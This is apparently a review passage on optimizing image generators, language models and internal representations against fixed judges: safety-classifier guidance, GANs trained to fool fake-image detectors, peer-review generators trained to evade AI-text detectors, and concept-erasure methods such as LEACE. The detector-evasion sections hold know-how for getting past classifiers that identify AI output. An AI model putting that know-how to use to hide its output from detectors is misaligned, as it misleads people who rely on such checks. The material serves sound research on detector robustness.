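Adversarially trained classifiers are natural candidates for guidance because their gradients tend to follow visible features. An ordinary robust classifier is unsuitable, however, because it was not trained on the noisy pictures that occur during sampling. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad therefore trained a robust classifier on noisy pictures. They added random noise to each training picture, then an adversarial change, and stopped the attack as soon as it fooled the classifier. Without this early stop, the combined noise could overwhelm the classifier at the beginning of training.

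They tested it on ImageNet with a diffusion model that already took the class label as input. In the table, precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.65 | 5.91 |
| Ordinary noise-aware classifier | 0.78 | 0.59 | 2.97 |
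| Robust noise-aware classifier | 0.82 | 0.56 | 2.85 |

Robust guidance raised precision but reduced variety somewhat, and its advantage in FID was small. The researchers also showed people pairs of pictures made from the same label and the same random starting point, one with each type of guidance. People clearly preferred the robust version. This helps answer Ho and Salimans's objection, because human preferences do not depend on Inception. But the survey compared only the two types of guidance, so it does not show how much of the larger improvement from 5.91 to 2.97 people could see.

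Researchers still use robust classifiers as guides. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Bojan Sellam and colleagues, 2026) applies one to flow models, which turn noise into pictures along a smooth path. The classifier learns to tell the model's unfinished pictures from those made by running the model backward from real pictures. Its gradient is then used to correct the model's unfinished pictures.

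A classifier can have a low training loss and still have unreliable gradients. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the average negative log of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, but guidance depends on how quickly that probability changes as the picture changes. In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) worked out when a low loss is enough to make the gradients reliable.

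Their counterexample adds small, rapid ripples to the correct probabilities. For example, suppose the true probability of a label is 0.5 everywhere along one coordinate x, but a classifier outputs 0.5 + 0.001 · sin(10,000x). Its error never exceeds 0.001, and its KL divergence from the true probabilities is at most about 0.000002 nats. The true gradient of the log-probability is 0, but the classifier's gradient swings between about −20 and 20. If the ripples shrink and their frequency rises faster than their height falls, the loss gets even closer to its minimum while the gradient error grows without limit.

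The guarantee excludes such ripples by requiring the classifier to be as smooth as the true label probabilities. Suppose the classifier's average KL divergence from those probabilities is ε², where ε is now a small number and not the noise. Then the mean squared error of its gradient is at most of order d · ε, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of coordinates in the picture. Reducing the KL divergence by a factor of 100 therefore reduces this bound by only about a factor of 10. Sahu and colleagues also construct a case that reaches this rate, so no proof could improve it substantially under the same conditions.

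If the classifier is accurate and smooth at every noise level, the guided pictures also follow approximately the right distribution for the label, apart from errors in the diffusion model and from taking finite steps. This guarantees removal in a limited sense, because with the label "safe" the sampler would produce pictures in proportion to how often similar pictures are labeled safe in the data. But the smoothness of a real network is hard to verify, and if the labelers overlooked some kind of unsafe picture, accurate guidance would reproduce their mistake. The result also concerns guidance at its natural scale of 1, which pushes the sampler toward the classifier's most extreme scores less than larger scales do.

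### Checking one safety classifier with another

Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, tested whether a frozen safety classifier could remove unsafe content from generated pictures. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, and left its parameters unchanged. Their method generates a complete picture, backpropagates the classifier's gradient through all 50 denoising steps, and uses it to adjust the random noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt. It then generates the picture again.

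A penalty keeps the adjusted noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because the picture deteriorates otherwise. The process stops when the classifier scores the picture as more likely safe than not, or after 25 rounds. More than 60% of cases needed three rounds or fewer.

The main frozen judge was Q16. According to *UnsafeBench* (2024), Q16 uses CLIP to turn a picture into a list of numbers, then compares that list with two others, one representing morally positive pictures and one representing negative pictures. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still uses Q16, together with a nudity detector.

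Peng and colleagues chose 331 prompts that a public benchmark lists as producing inappropriate pictures more than 90% of the time. Without optimization, Q16 flagged 73% of single pictures, and 43% when the researchers kept the safest of ten. After optimization, it flagged almost none. The researchers also asked Llava, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether each picture was inappropriate. Llava flagged 20% of the best-of-ten pictures and 3% of the optimized ones.

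On 50 violent prompts designed to evade safety measures, the share of images flagged by Q16 fell from 76% to 0%, and the share flagged by Llava, a held-out judge, fell from 56% to 8%. Llava still flagged four images that Q16 had passed, but most of the improvement held up.

As a further check, they optimized against a different safety classifier, MHSC, which was trained on 800 labeled pictures made by text-to-image models. Q16 and a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, then rated the results.

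| Measure | Before optimization | After optimization against MHSC |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Q16 | 43% | 10% |
| Flagged by the vision-language model | 31% | 7% |
| Match with the prompt (CLIP score) | 27.26 | 22.33 |

Both held-out judges flagged about 77% fewer pictures, so most of the improvement was not specific to MHSC. In the reverse test, Peng and colleagues optimized against Q16 and checked with MHSC, which had flagged 33% of the pictures before optimization. They report that the two classifiers gave consistent results and conclude that the method does not exploit its judge.

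Their results on newer image generators also allow a numerical check of optimization against Q16:

| Generator | Flagged by Q16, before → after | Flagged by the vision-language model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 91% → 15% | 86% → 17% |
| SD3 | 78% → 11% | 53% → 7% |
| FLUX | 44% → 3% | 27% → 6% |

For SDXL and SD3, the held-out judge's rate fell by about the same proportion as Q16's. For FLUX, it fell by 78%, compared with 93% for Q16's, so a small amount of hiding is more plausible there.

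This agreement is good evidence that the pictures changed in ways that more than one judge can detect. The remaining pictures may still be unsafe, because the judges can miss the same things. Two classifiers that are each wrong about 26% of pictures would both be wrong about 7% if their errors were independent, but about 26% if their errors were identical.

Q16 is known to miss nudity because its training pictures included no explicit examples. On a test set of explicit and ordinary pictures, Peng and colleagues found that it classified only 45% of the pictures correctly and detected only 26% of the inappropriate ones. Optimization against Q16 doesn't change a picture that Q16 already classifies as safe, so nudity can remain without having been hidden by the optimization. Missed nudity could also make the 10% in the cross-check too low when Q16 is the held-out judge.

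MHSC is also an unreliable standard. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) tested it on 1,992 generated pictures that two people had labeled and found it 74.30% accurate. Labeling every picture safe would have been 85% accurate, because 1,697 of them were safe. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion, apparently MHSC, agreed with human labels on 73.5% of 400 pictures, compared with 89.2% for a moderation service.

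The published examples suggest that the optimizer often removed the unwanted content by changing what the image depicted. A train "covered with graffiti" lost its graffiti, a picture of pills and a skull kept only the pills, and an eerie scene with a unicorn and a cartoon frog became a peaceful landscape. The unwanted content was actually removed in these examples, but some of the changes also replaced much of what the user asked for.

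Peng and colleagues measured this cost by optimizing the prompt encoding and the noise separately, with Q16 as the judge:

| What the optimizer could change | Flagged by Q16 | Match with the prompt (CLIP score) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 20% | 26.66 |
| Prompt encoding only | 3% | 20.78 |
| Both | 0% | 23.89 |

Changing only the noise kept the pictures closest to the request but left many that Q16 still flagged. With access to the prompt encoding, the optimizer could easily change what the picture showed, which may be why it did not need the nearly invisible changes that fool classifiers when an optimizer edits pixels. The optimization was also light, since it stopped as soon as the judge rated the picture more likely safe than not. A stricter threshold or many more rounds could produce a different mix of removal and hiding.

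## Training an image generator against a fixed detector of generated images

Peng and colleagues adjusted one picture at a time and left the image generator unchanged. An optimizer can also change the generator itself, so that every picture it makes afterwards passes the judge. In the experiments below, the judge is a detector, a classifier that labels a picture as real or generated, and the concept is "distinguishable from a real photograph". Unlike nudity, this concept has no fixed content. It covers any consistent difference from real photographs, including differences nobody has noticed yet.

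Many of these experiments use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. The discriminator keeps learning throughout, so it is not a frozen judge. It also misses some small, consistent flaws, known as artifacts, and a separate detector trained on a finished generator's pictures can usually use these to recognize the pictures as generated. Researchers can then freeze this detector and train the generator against it as well.

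### Fine-tuning one generator

In *What makes fake images detectable?* (2020), Chai, Bau and colleagues started with Progressive GAN, a generator of celebrity faces, and a detector that identified its pictures with 100% accuracy. The detector scores many small patches of a picture separately and averages the results, so it relies more on local texture than on the layout of the face. The researchers then continued training the generator with an extra loss term that rewarded pictures the frozen detector classified as real. They kept the GAN's discriminator in the loss so that the faces would stay realistic.

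Fine-tuning the generator against the fixed detector lowered the detector's accuracy to below 65%. Half the test pictures were real, so guessing would give 50%. If the detector still accepted every real photograph, it caught fewer than 30% of the generated ones. The generated faces looked much the same as before. Chai and colleagues then trained a second detector on the fine-tuned generator's pictures, and accuracy recovered.

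To find out what the second detector relied on, they took the most informative patch in each picture and used another network to identify what it showed. The second detector relied less on the background and more on facial features than the first. The generator apparently hid artifacts most easily in plain backgrounds, while those in hair and other finely textured areas remained detectable.

The drop in accuracy also exaggerates how much evidence the first detector lost, because accuracy depends on a fixed cutoff. Fine-tuning had less effect on average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks generated pictures above real ones at any cutoff. Suppose real photographs score 0.1 for "generated", and the generator's pictures used to score 0.9 but now score 0.3. A cutoff of 0.5 now misses all the generated pictures, but a cutoff of 0.2 would still catch them.

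A fresh detector can also succeed by recognizing an irrelevant difference, such as file format. When Chai and colleagues saved real and generated pictures in different formats, a detector learned to recognize the format, and its average precision on three unfamiliar kinds of generator rose to 100%, from between 47% and 65%. To prevent this in their main experiments, they resized and saved both kinds of picture in the same way.

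### Training pools of generators

A single fine-tuned generator might have peculiarities that others lack. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, therefore trained whole pools of generators and detectors. They used StyleGAN2, a leading face generator of the time, and a collection of 70,000 photographs of faces. Every generator started from different random parameters and took about a week to train on eight graphics processors. The experiment had four steps:

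1. Train a pool of ordinary generators.
2. Train several detectors, each on real photographs and on pictures from 15 of the generators.
3. Freeze one detector and train new generators from scratch against it.
4. Test the new generators on held-out detectors, which had learned from a separate set of generators.

Detectors had to be trained on images from several generators before they could reliably recognize images from an unfamiliar one, and with enough generators they became extremely accurate. Independently trained generators must therefore share many artifacts, though they differ in others.

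In step 3, each new generator minimizes the loss

L = −[log D(G(w)) + φ · Σ log C_j(G(w))]

Here w is the random input and G(w) is the picture. D is the discriminator's probability that the picture is real, and C_j is the same probability from the frozen detector of round j. The sum covers all earlier rounds, so at first it has only one term. The weight φ sets how much the frozen detectors count, and Pathak and Dufour set it to 0.001. If the discriminator gives a picture a 50% chance of being real, it adds 0.69 to the loss. A frozen detector that gives the same picture a one-in-a-million chance adds only 0.014. Even this small weight was enough for the generators to fool the frozen detector early in training.

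### Which other detectors missed the pictures

Pathak and Dufour repeated the experiment with three standard classifier designs. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 each have more than 20 million parameters, while MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million. The table gives the average share of generated pictures that held-out detectors caught. All the detectors recognized at least 98% of real photographs as real.

| Held-out detector | Generators trained against ResNet-50 | Generators trained against Inception-v3 | Generators trained against MobileNetV2 |
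|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

Almost all pictures from the first group of generators passed as real when checked with another ResNet-50, but an Inception-v3 detector still caught half of them. Pathak and Dufour infer that the two large designs rely on largely different artifacts. There is some overlap, however. Inception-v3 detectors caught nearly all pictures from ordinary generators, so training against ResNet-50 had also weakened much of the evidence that Inception-v3 used.

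The 41% for MobileNetV2 against MobileNetV2 is an average of very different results. Pathak and Dufour trained one generator against each of ten MobileNetV2 detectors, numbered 0 to 9, and tested every generator on every detector. Detectors 0 to 5 formed one cluster, and detectors 6 and 7 another. The ranges below exclude the detector each generator trained against.

| Held-out MobileNetV2 detectors | Generators trained against one of 0–5 | Generators trained against 6 or 7 |
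|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Caught 5–22% | Caught 98–100% |
| 6 and 7 | Caught 17–59% | Caught 2–21% |

These detectors had the same design and task, but the share of pictures they caught from a generator trained against detector 6 ranged from 2% to 100%, depending on which held-out detector was used. Pathak and Dufour suspect that a small network can learn only some of the available artifacts, so two networks of the same design may learn different ones. When they trained a generator against several MobileNetV2 detectors at once, it became better at fooling the held-out ones.

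Transfer between detectors was also asymmetric. Detectors 6 and 7 caught 3% of pictures from the generator trained against detector 9, but detector 9 caught 60% and 70% of pictures from the generators trained against detectors 6 and 7. This would happen if detector 9 had learned the artifacts that the other two used and some additional ones. A generator that avoids all the artifacts detector 9 uses would then fool all three, but one trained against detector 6 or 7 could still produce the additional artifacts.

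### Five rounds of training

Pathak and Dufour then repeated the whole cycle with ResNet-50 detectors. Round 0 used ordinary generators. In each later round, new generators trained against one frozen detector from every earlier round, and new detectors then trained on their pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that each round's detectors caught from generators they had not trained on. The last row gives FID, a measure of picture quality.

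| Detectors from | Round 0 pictures | Round 1 pictures | Round 2 pictures | Round 3 pictures | Round 4 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 99.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Round 1 | 0.0% | 99.6% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Round 2 | 0.1% | 73.4% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 3 | 0.4% | 86.8% | 18.4% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Round 4 | 0.7% | 71.3% | 51.0% | 6.8% | 85.8% |
| FID (lower is better) | 36.98 | 36.62 | 36.67 | 36.39 | 36.83 |

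Older detectors caught at most 5.3% of the pictures from later rounds. Newly trained detectors caught 99.3%, 99.6%, 95.7%, 93.1% and 85.8% of the pictures from their own round. Those pictures came from generators not used to train them, so the new artifacts were common to independently trained generators. Pathak and Dufour suggest that StyleGAN2 is more prone to some artifacts than others, so when training rules out one set, most generators move to the same next set.

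A generator could fool a detector while keeping its old artifacts, by adding some other pattern that outweighs them. The first column of the table is better evidence that the old artifacts are gone. The round 1 detectors learned from scratch to tell round 1 pictures from real photographs, and they could have used any round 0 artifacts that remained. If they had, they should also have recognized round 0 pictures, but they detected none. The old artifacts may still have survived in a weaker form if the detectors learned the new ones instead because they were easier to learn.

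Pathak and Dufour also followed the change within a single generator by continuing to train a finished round 0 generator against a frozen round 0 detector. A held-out round 0 detector soon stopped detecting its pictures. At the same time, a held-out round 1 detector, which had not detected them before, began to do so.

Whether this counts as removal depends on how we define the concept. The training largely removed the artifacts that ResNet-50 detectors find in ordinary StyleGAN2 pictures, but if the concept is "distinguishable from a real photograph", the training hid it, because a fresh detector could still distinguish nearly all the pictures in the next round. A frozen detector can only push a generator away from the artifacts the detector has learned, because its gradient contains no information about other artifacts, including new ones the generator produces in response.

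Pathak and Dufour suggest that the fall to 85.8% in the last round happened because the generators were starting to differ from one another, so what a detector learned from 15 of them applied less well to the rest. If so, a detector trained on the generator that made a picture could still detect it as easily as before, and the fall need not mean that real removal had begun.

FID stayed between 36.4 and 37.0, and the researchers saw no drop in quality when they looked at the pictures. But FID is a rough guide to realism. StyleGAN2 users often pull the generator's internal code toward its average value to avoid odd-looking faces, which also makes the results more alike. Doing this worsened FID from about 37 to about 81, even though the faces look better.

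### How old artifacts return

In a variant of the experiment, each generator trained against a detector from only the most recent round. The generators then alternated between two sets of artifacts. Suppose ordinary generators produce artifact A:

- The round 0 detectors learn A, so the round 1 generators avoid A and produce B.
- The round 1 detectors learn B. They have no reason to learn A, because the pictures they train on no longer contain it.
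- The round 2 generators have to avoid only B, so they return to A.

The round 2 generators fool the latest detectors, but the detectors from two rounds earlier easily catch their images. In the main experiment, the generators were also trained against the older detectors, so they had to produce a third kind of image that would fool both.

A developer who replaces an old detector with a fresh one can therefore lose the ability to catch ordinary generated pictures. One remedy is to keep the old pictures in the training data. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 against a ResNet-50 detector, then retrained the detector on both its original training data and pictures from the fine-tuned generator. The detector's accuracy on one test set of ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures and real photographs fell from 99.8% to 99.4% after retraining.

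The retrained detector also got better at recognizing pictures from other generators. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 78.1% after one round, 79.4% after two and 80.1% after three. Cao and colleagues think the later rounds mostly revisited similar weaknesses. New artifacts could still have appeared in every round, because the benchmarks measure accuracy on other generators' pictures, not on the latest pictures made to fool the detector. *SPARED* (2026) also describes a detector trained on fixed data as a "stationary target". It alternates between training an image editor to produce harder fakes and retraining the detector. The detector's accuracy on three outside benchmarks improved from round to round.

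### When the pictures deteriorate

Unlike StyleGAN2, a much smaller generator of handwritten digits could not change its artifacts without visibly changing its images. Pathak and Dufour trained this generator, a DCGAN, against a simple detector with two main layers. As they increased the weight φ, the generator learned to fool the detector used in its loss, but held-out detectors of the same design still recognized its digits as generated.

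The researchers then raised φ as high as a million. The digits remained recognizable at 0.01 and 0.1. From 1 upward, the output collapsed into rows of nearly identical strokes and eventually into patterns that were not digits. This is replacement, because the generator satisfied the frozen detector by no longer producing recognizable digits. The difference between the two experiments may arise because a simple black-and-white digit has few places where an artifact can be changed without changing the digit. But the experiments also used different generators and detectors, so they cannot isolate the cause.

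Cao and colleagues found a similar danger with Stable Diffusion. They normally add a penalty to keep each new picture close to the one the original generator would have made from the same prompt and noise. The penalty compares the two pictures' features in another network and discourages large visible changes. The researchers rated the results with HPSv3, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer. The pictures scored 4.37 with the penalty at its usual strength and 0.01 without it. Those made without the penalty no longer looked realistic or matched their prompts.

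### When the detector rewards visible improvements

Training against a detector that recognizes visible flaws, such as the oily-looking skin common in generated portraits, might make pictures look more real. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on FLUX.1-dev, a more recent text-to-image model, using reinforcement learning with rewards from two frozen detectors. Forensic-Chat detects oily skin and other visible flaws, such as malformed hands, while OmniAID responds to subtler statistical traces. A third reward encouraged pictures to match their prompts.

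They then tested the model with the two detectors used in training and with two judges that were not used in training, a detector called Effort and GPT-5. Higher scores in the table mean that the judge rated the picture as more realistic. The last row shows how often GPT-5 picked the generated picture over a real photograph as the more realistic of the two.

| Judge | Role | Original model | Trained model |
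|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat | Training | 40.91 | 70.59 |
| OmniAID | Training | 21.32 | 37.85 |
| Effort | Held-out | 14.85 | 31.71 |
| GPT-5 | Held-out | 43.03 | 92.79 |
| GPT-5, choosing between generated and real | Held-out | 12.61% | 43.41% |

Scores from both held-out judges improved greatly, so the generator had not merely exploited its two training detectors. Sample pictures also show more natural skin and finer detail. Some of the gain may come from the ordinary training on real photographs that preceded the reinforcement learning. However, when Ye and colleagues instead used either of two models of human preference as the reward, the score from Effort fell slightly and the score from GPT-5 hardly changed.

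The improvement was incomplete. When a language model rewrote the prompts to add realistic detail, GPT-5 chose the trained system's pictures over photographs in 50.15% of comparisons, about the rate expected from a judge that could not tell them apart. But Effort's score was only 38.35, so the pictures still carried traces that another detector could pick up. Ye and colleagues did not train a fresh detector on the new pictures, which would be a stricter test.

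### The same test on AI-written peer reviews

Li, Duarte and Li (2026), in *PEERREVEAL*, ran a similar experiment with text. They trained small language models to review scientific papers in text that detectors would not identify as AI-written. Four frozen detectors supplied the feedback: SEM-Detect, RADAR, ANCHOR and an early version of their own detector, PeerReveal. A separate quality check discouraged incoherent or generic reviews.

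The table shows the share of AI-written reviews that each detector caught before and after this training. Each detector's cutoff was set so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of human-written reviews. "Training family" means that a version of the detector supplied feedback during the training. The two fresh detectors had trained on reviews from the optimized models.

| Detector | Role | Caught before | Caught after |
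|---|---|---|---|
| SEM-Detect | Training family | 38% | 0% |
| PeerReveal-Base | Training family | 82% | 4% |
| ANCHOR | Training family | 58% | 5% |
| RADAR | Training family | 15% | 21% |
| TF | Held-out | 42% | 23% |
| EditLens | Held-out | 99.7% | 59% |
| RoBERTa | Held-out | 90% | 70% |
| RoBERTa, retrained | Fresh | 99% | 57% |
| PeerReveal, final version | Fresh | 100% | 51% |

Three of the four detector families used in training almost stopped catching the reviews, while the held-out detectors declined less. RADAR had caught few reviews to begin with and improved slightly at this cutoff.

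The fresh detectors did much worse than those in the StyleGAN2 experiment. Both caught only 37% of the reviews of machine learning papers, though they caught all the reviews of psychology and social science papers. The ordinary RoBERTa detector caught 63% of the machine learning reviews despite never having trained on such reviews, so the fresh detectors' low rate does not show that those reviews had become indistinguishable from human ones.

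## Removing an attribute from a model's internal representation

A network whose only task is to predict a person's profession from a biography may also encode the person's gender in its internal representation of the text. Developers who don't want decisions to depend on gender can try to change the representation until no classifier can recover it. They optimize a vector inside the network, and the judge is a probe, a classifier that predicts the attribute from that vector. Evidence that gender is gone has to come from other probes or from a proof, because nobody can check by looking at the vector, as they could with an object in a picture.

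### Deleting one fixed direction

A word embedding gives each word a vector, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its projection on a gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". This score is a very simple frozen judge. Their debiasing method sets the projection to zero for every word that is not inherently gendered, so "nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he".

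Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, trained a new judge, a nonlinear classifier, on these vectors. They used the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly toward either gender before debiasing, 1,000 for training and the rest for testing. The classifier predicted the original lean with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% on the original vectors. They ran the same test on embeddings that another team had trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate, which users can then drop. Accuracy was 96.53%, compared with 98.65% for ordinary embeddings.

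Gender information survived because deleting one direction leaves most distances between words almost unchanged. "Nurse" can still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". When Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using gender labels, the clusters matched the words' original gender bias for 92.5% of the words under the first method and 85.6% under the second.

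They conclude that both methods mostly hide the bias. Some of what remains could be ordinary meaning that correlates with gender. The 1,000 words included "sew" and "teammates", and a vector for "sew" with no information about gender would probably also contain less about sewing.

### Training against an adversary that keeps learning

Adversarial removal replaces the fixed direction with an adversary, a probe that continues to learn as the representation changes. An encoder h turns a text x into a vector. A task classifier c uses the vector to predict the task label y, and the adversary a uses it to predict the attribute z. Training has two parts:

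- The adversary minimizes L(a(h(x)), z), its own prediction error.
- The encoder and task classifier minimize L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(a(h(x)), z), so their loss falls when the task predictions improve or the adversary does worse.

The weight λ sets how much the adversary's errors count.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried to remove the author's race, gender and age group from a model's internal representation of tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, and another was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. For race, they used 166,000 training tweets labeled by another model based on the author's location and words, so the labels partly reflect dialect. For gender and age, they used 160,000 tweets from 436 hand-labeled users. They balanced the data so that guessing an attribute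 would be right 50% of the time, even for someone who knew the task label.

During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, as if the attribute were gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets.

| Task | Attribute | Fresh classifier, no adversarial training | Fresh classifier, after adversarial training |
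|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information. The fresh classifier's accuracy above chance fell from 14.5 points to 6.0 for race in the sentiment task, but only from 10.1 to 8.5 for gender. On tweets not used in adversarial training, a fresh classifier recovered race with 59.7% accuracy in the sentiment task.

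Because the adversary kept learning, this was a harder test for the encoder than a frozen judge would have been. The fresh classifier may have done better than the adversary because it trained on the finished encoder, while the adversary trained on one that was still changing.

Elazar and Goldberg also considered whether the encoder had just memorized how to disguise the training tweets. If so, fresh classifiers should have failed on those tweets, but they recovered the attributes with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy. Making the adversary larger or increasing λ helped only in some settings. For race in the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once reduced the fresh classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten adversaries the task classifier could not learn its task.

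In ten repetitions of the experiment, at least nine fresh classifiers correctly identified the author's labeled race from some tweets, including ones with dialect spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand". These tweets tended to use rarer words than tweets on which the classifiers split evenly. Rare words may appear too seldom during training for the encoder to learn to disguise them.

### How a probe can misdirect removal

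A better adversary might not solve the problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe is a poor stand-in for a concept, because it also uses features that merely correlate with the concept. They prove that this can happen even when those features do not improve its accuracy. Their proof makes four main assumptions:

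- The representation consists of separate task features and concept features.
- A linear rule can predict the concept perfectly from the concept features alone.
- Among the examples closest to that rule's boundary, the task features also predict the concept.
- The encoder stays fixed, and training finds the linear probe with the largest margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example.

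The first two assumptions should make it easy for a probe to use only the concept features, but the trained probe still gives some weight to the task features.

For example, suppose each vector contains a profession coordinate followed by a gender coordinate, and the sign of the second coordinate gives the gender label. The four vectors are (1, 1), (−1, 3), (−1, −1) and (1, −3). A probe that uses only the second coordinate labels all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two coordinates also does, with a margin of 1.41, so training produces that probe.

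*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes a removal method called iterative null-space projection. The method trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction from every vector, then repeats with a new probe. The repetition is necessary because several directions may each carry part of the attribute. In the example, the first round removes the direction (1, 1), and the second removes (−1, 1).

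| Original vector | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

After one round, two of the vectors have lost both profession and gender, while the other two still reveal both. After two rounds, nothing is left.

Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for adversarial removal. Under similar assumptions, some encoder keeps concept features but leaves the adversary no more accurate than a perfect encoder would. This encoder also gives the task classifier a larger margin than the perfect encoder does, so training can favor it.

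They then tested both methods without imposing these assumptions, mostly with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The task in one dataset, MultiNLI, was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody". For null-space projection, they started with task classifiers that did not use the concept, so a sound removal method should have left their accuracy unchanged. But whenever the task and concept labels were correlated, the method eventually reduced the MultiNLI classifier to guessing. It also reduced the accuracy of two tweet classifiers to below 60%.

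Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic dataset where the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, adding or removing the concept in the text changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the round where its accuracy began to drop. At that round, the classifier relied on the concept more than it had before removal from the representation started. Adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the two Twitter datasets.

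Correlation also changes how to interpret a fresh judge's accuracy. If the task and concept labels agree in 80% of examples, a fresh judge can still predict the concept 80% of the time from a representation that contains only the task label. Elazar and Goldberg's balanced data avoid this problem, so 50% is the right target there. Kumar and colleagues count the loss of correlated task features as damage, because they define the concept by the features that would change if the concept changed. But someone who wants to stop anyone from inferring gender would have to remove those features too.

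### A guarantee against every linear classifier

However many probes fail to recover an attribute, an untested one might succeed. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition that covers all linear classifiers. A linear predictor has the form b + w · x, where x is the representation vector. If the average x is the same for every value of the attribute, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, which ignores x. Conversely, if no linear predictor can beat the best constant, the averages must be the same. This holds for losses that are convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy.

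The proof that equal averages are enough has three steps:

1. For a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least as high as the loss at its average prediction.
2. Because the predictor is linear, a group's average prediction equals the prediction at its average vector.
3. If all groups have the same average vector, they have the same average prediction, and a constant equal to that prediction does at least as well.

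Conversely, if the averages differ, giving a small weight to the difference between them lowers the cross-entropy below that of the best constant prediction.

LEACE makes the averages equal with the map

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix W whitens the data, rescaling it to vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses this. P keeps only the directions that correlate with the attribute after whitening. The formula therefore subtracts the part of the vector that is linearly related to the attribute. No other map made of a linear transformation and a constant shift achieves the same protection with a smaller mean squared change.

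Suppose group A contains the vectors (1, 2) and (1, 0), and group B contains (−1, 2) and (−1, −4), all equally common. The group averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For these data, the formula subtracts (1, 1) from each vector in A and adds it to each vector in B.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| A | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| B | (−1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| B | (−1, −4) | (0, −3) |

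Both averages are now (0, 0). Deleting the direction (1, 1) with a perpendicular projection would also make the averages equal, but the mean squared change would be 4.5 instead of 2.

After the LEACE map, no linear predictor can do better than a constant prediction. But a nonlinear classifier can still identify the attribute perfectly by assigning a vector to B whenever its second coordinate is more than 2 away from zero. Because an attribute hidden from linear judges can remain visible to nonlinear ones, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a separate test with a nonlinear probe.

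Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers average loss but not every measure of success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score may still rank most members of one group above most members of the other when the two groups have the same average. Suppose 90% of group A score −1 and 10% score 9, while 90% of group B score 1 and 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but the rule "positive means B" is right 90% of the time.

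In practice, LEACE does much less damage than null-space projection. Belrose and colleagues tested it on biographies represented by BERT, another language model. Afterward, linear gender classifiers did no better than guessing, while accuracy at predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and a linear classifier still did better than always choosing the most common part of speech. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues similarly found that a single projection based on group averages protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection.

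Belrose and colleagues also measured how much the profession classifier's accuracy differed between men and women. The typical gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors. One possible reason is that LEACE equalizes the averages across all biographies, not within each profession.

### Removing nonlinear information

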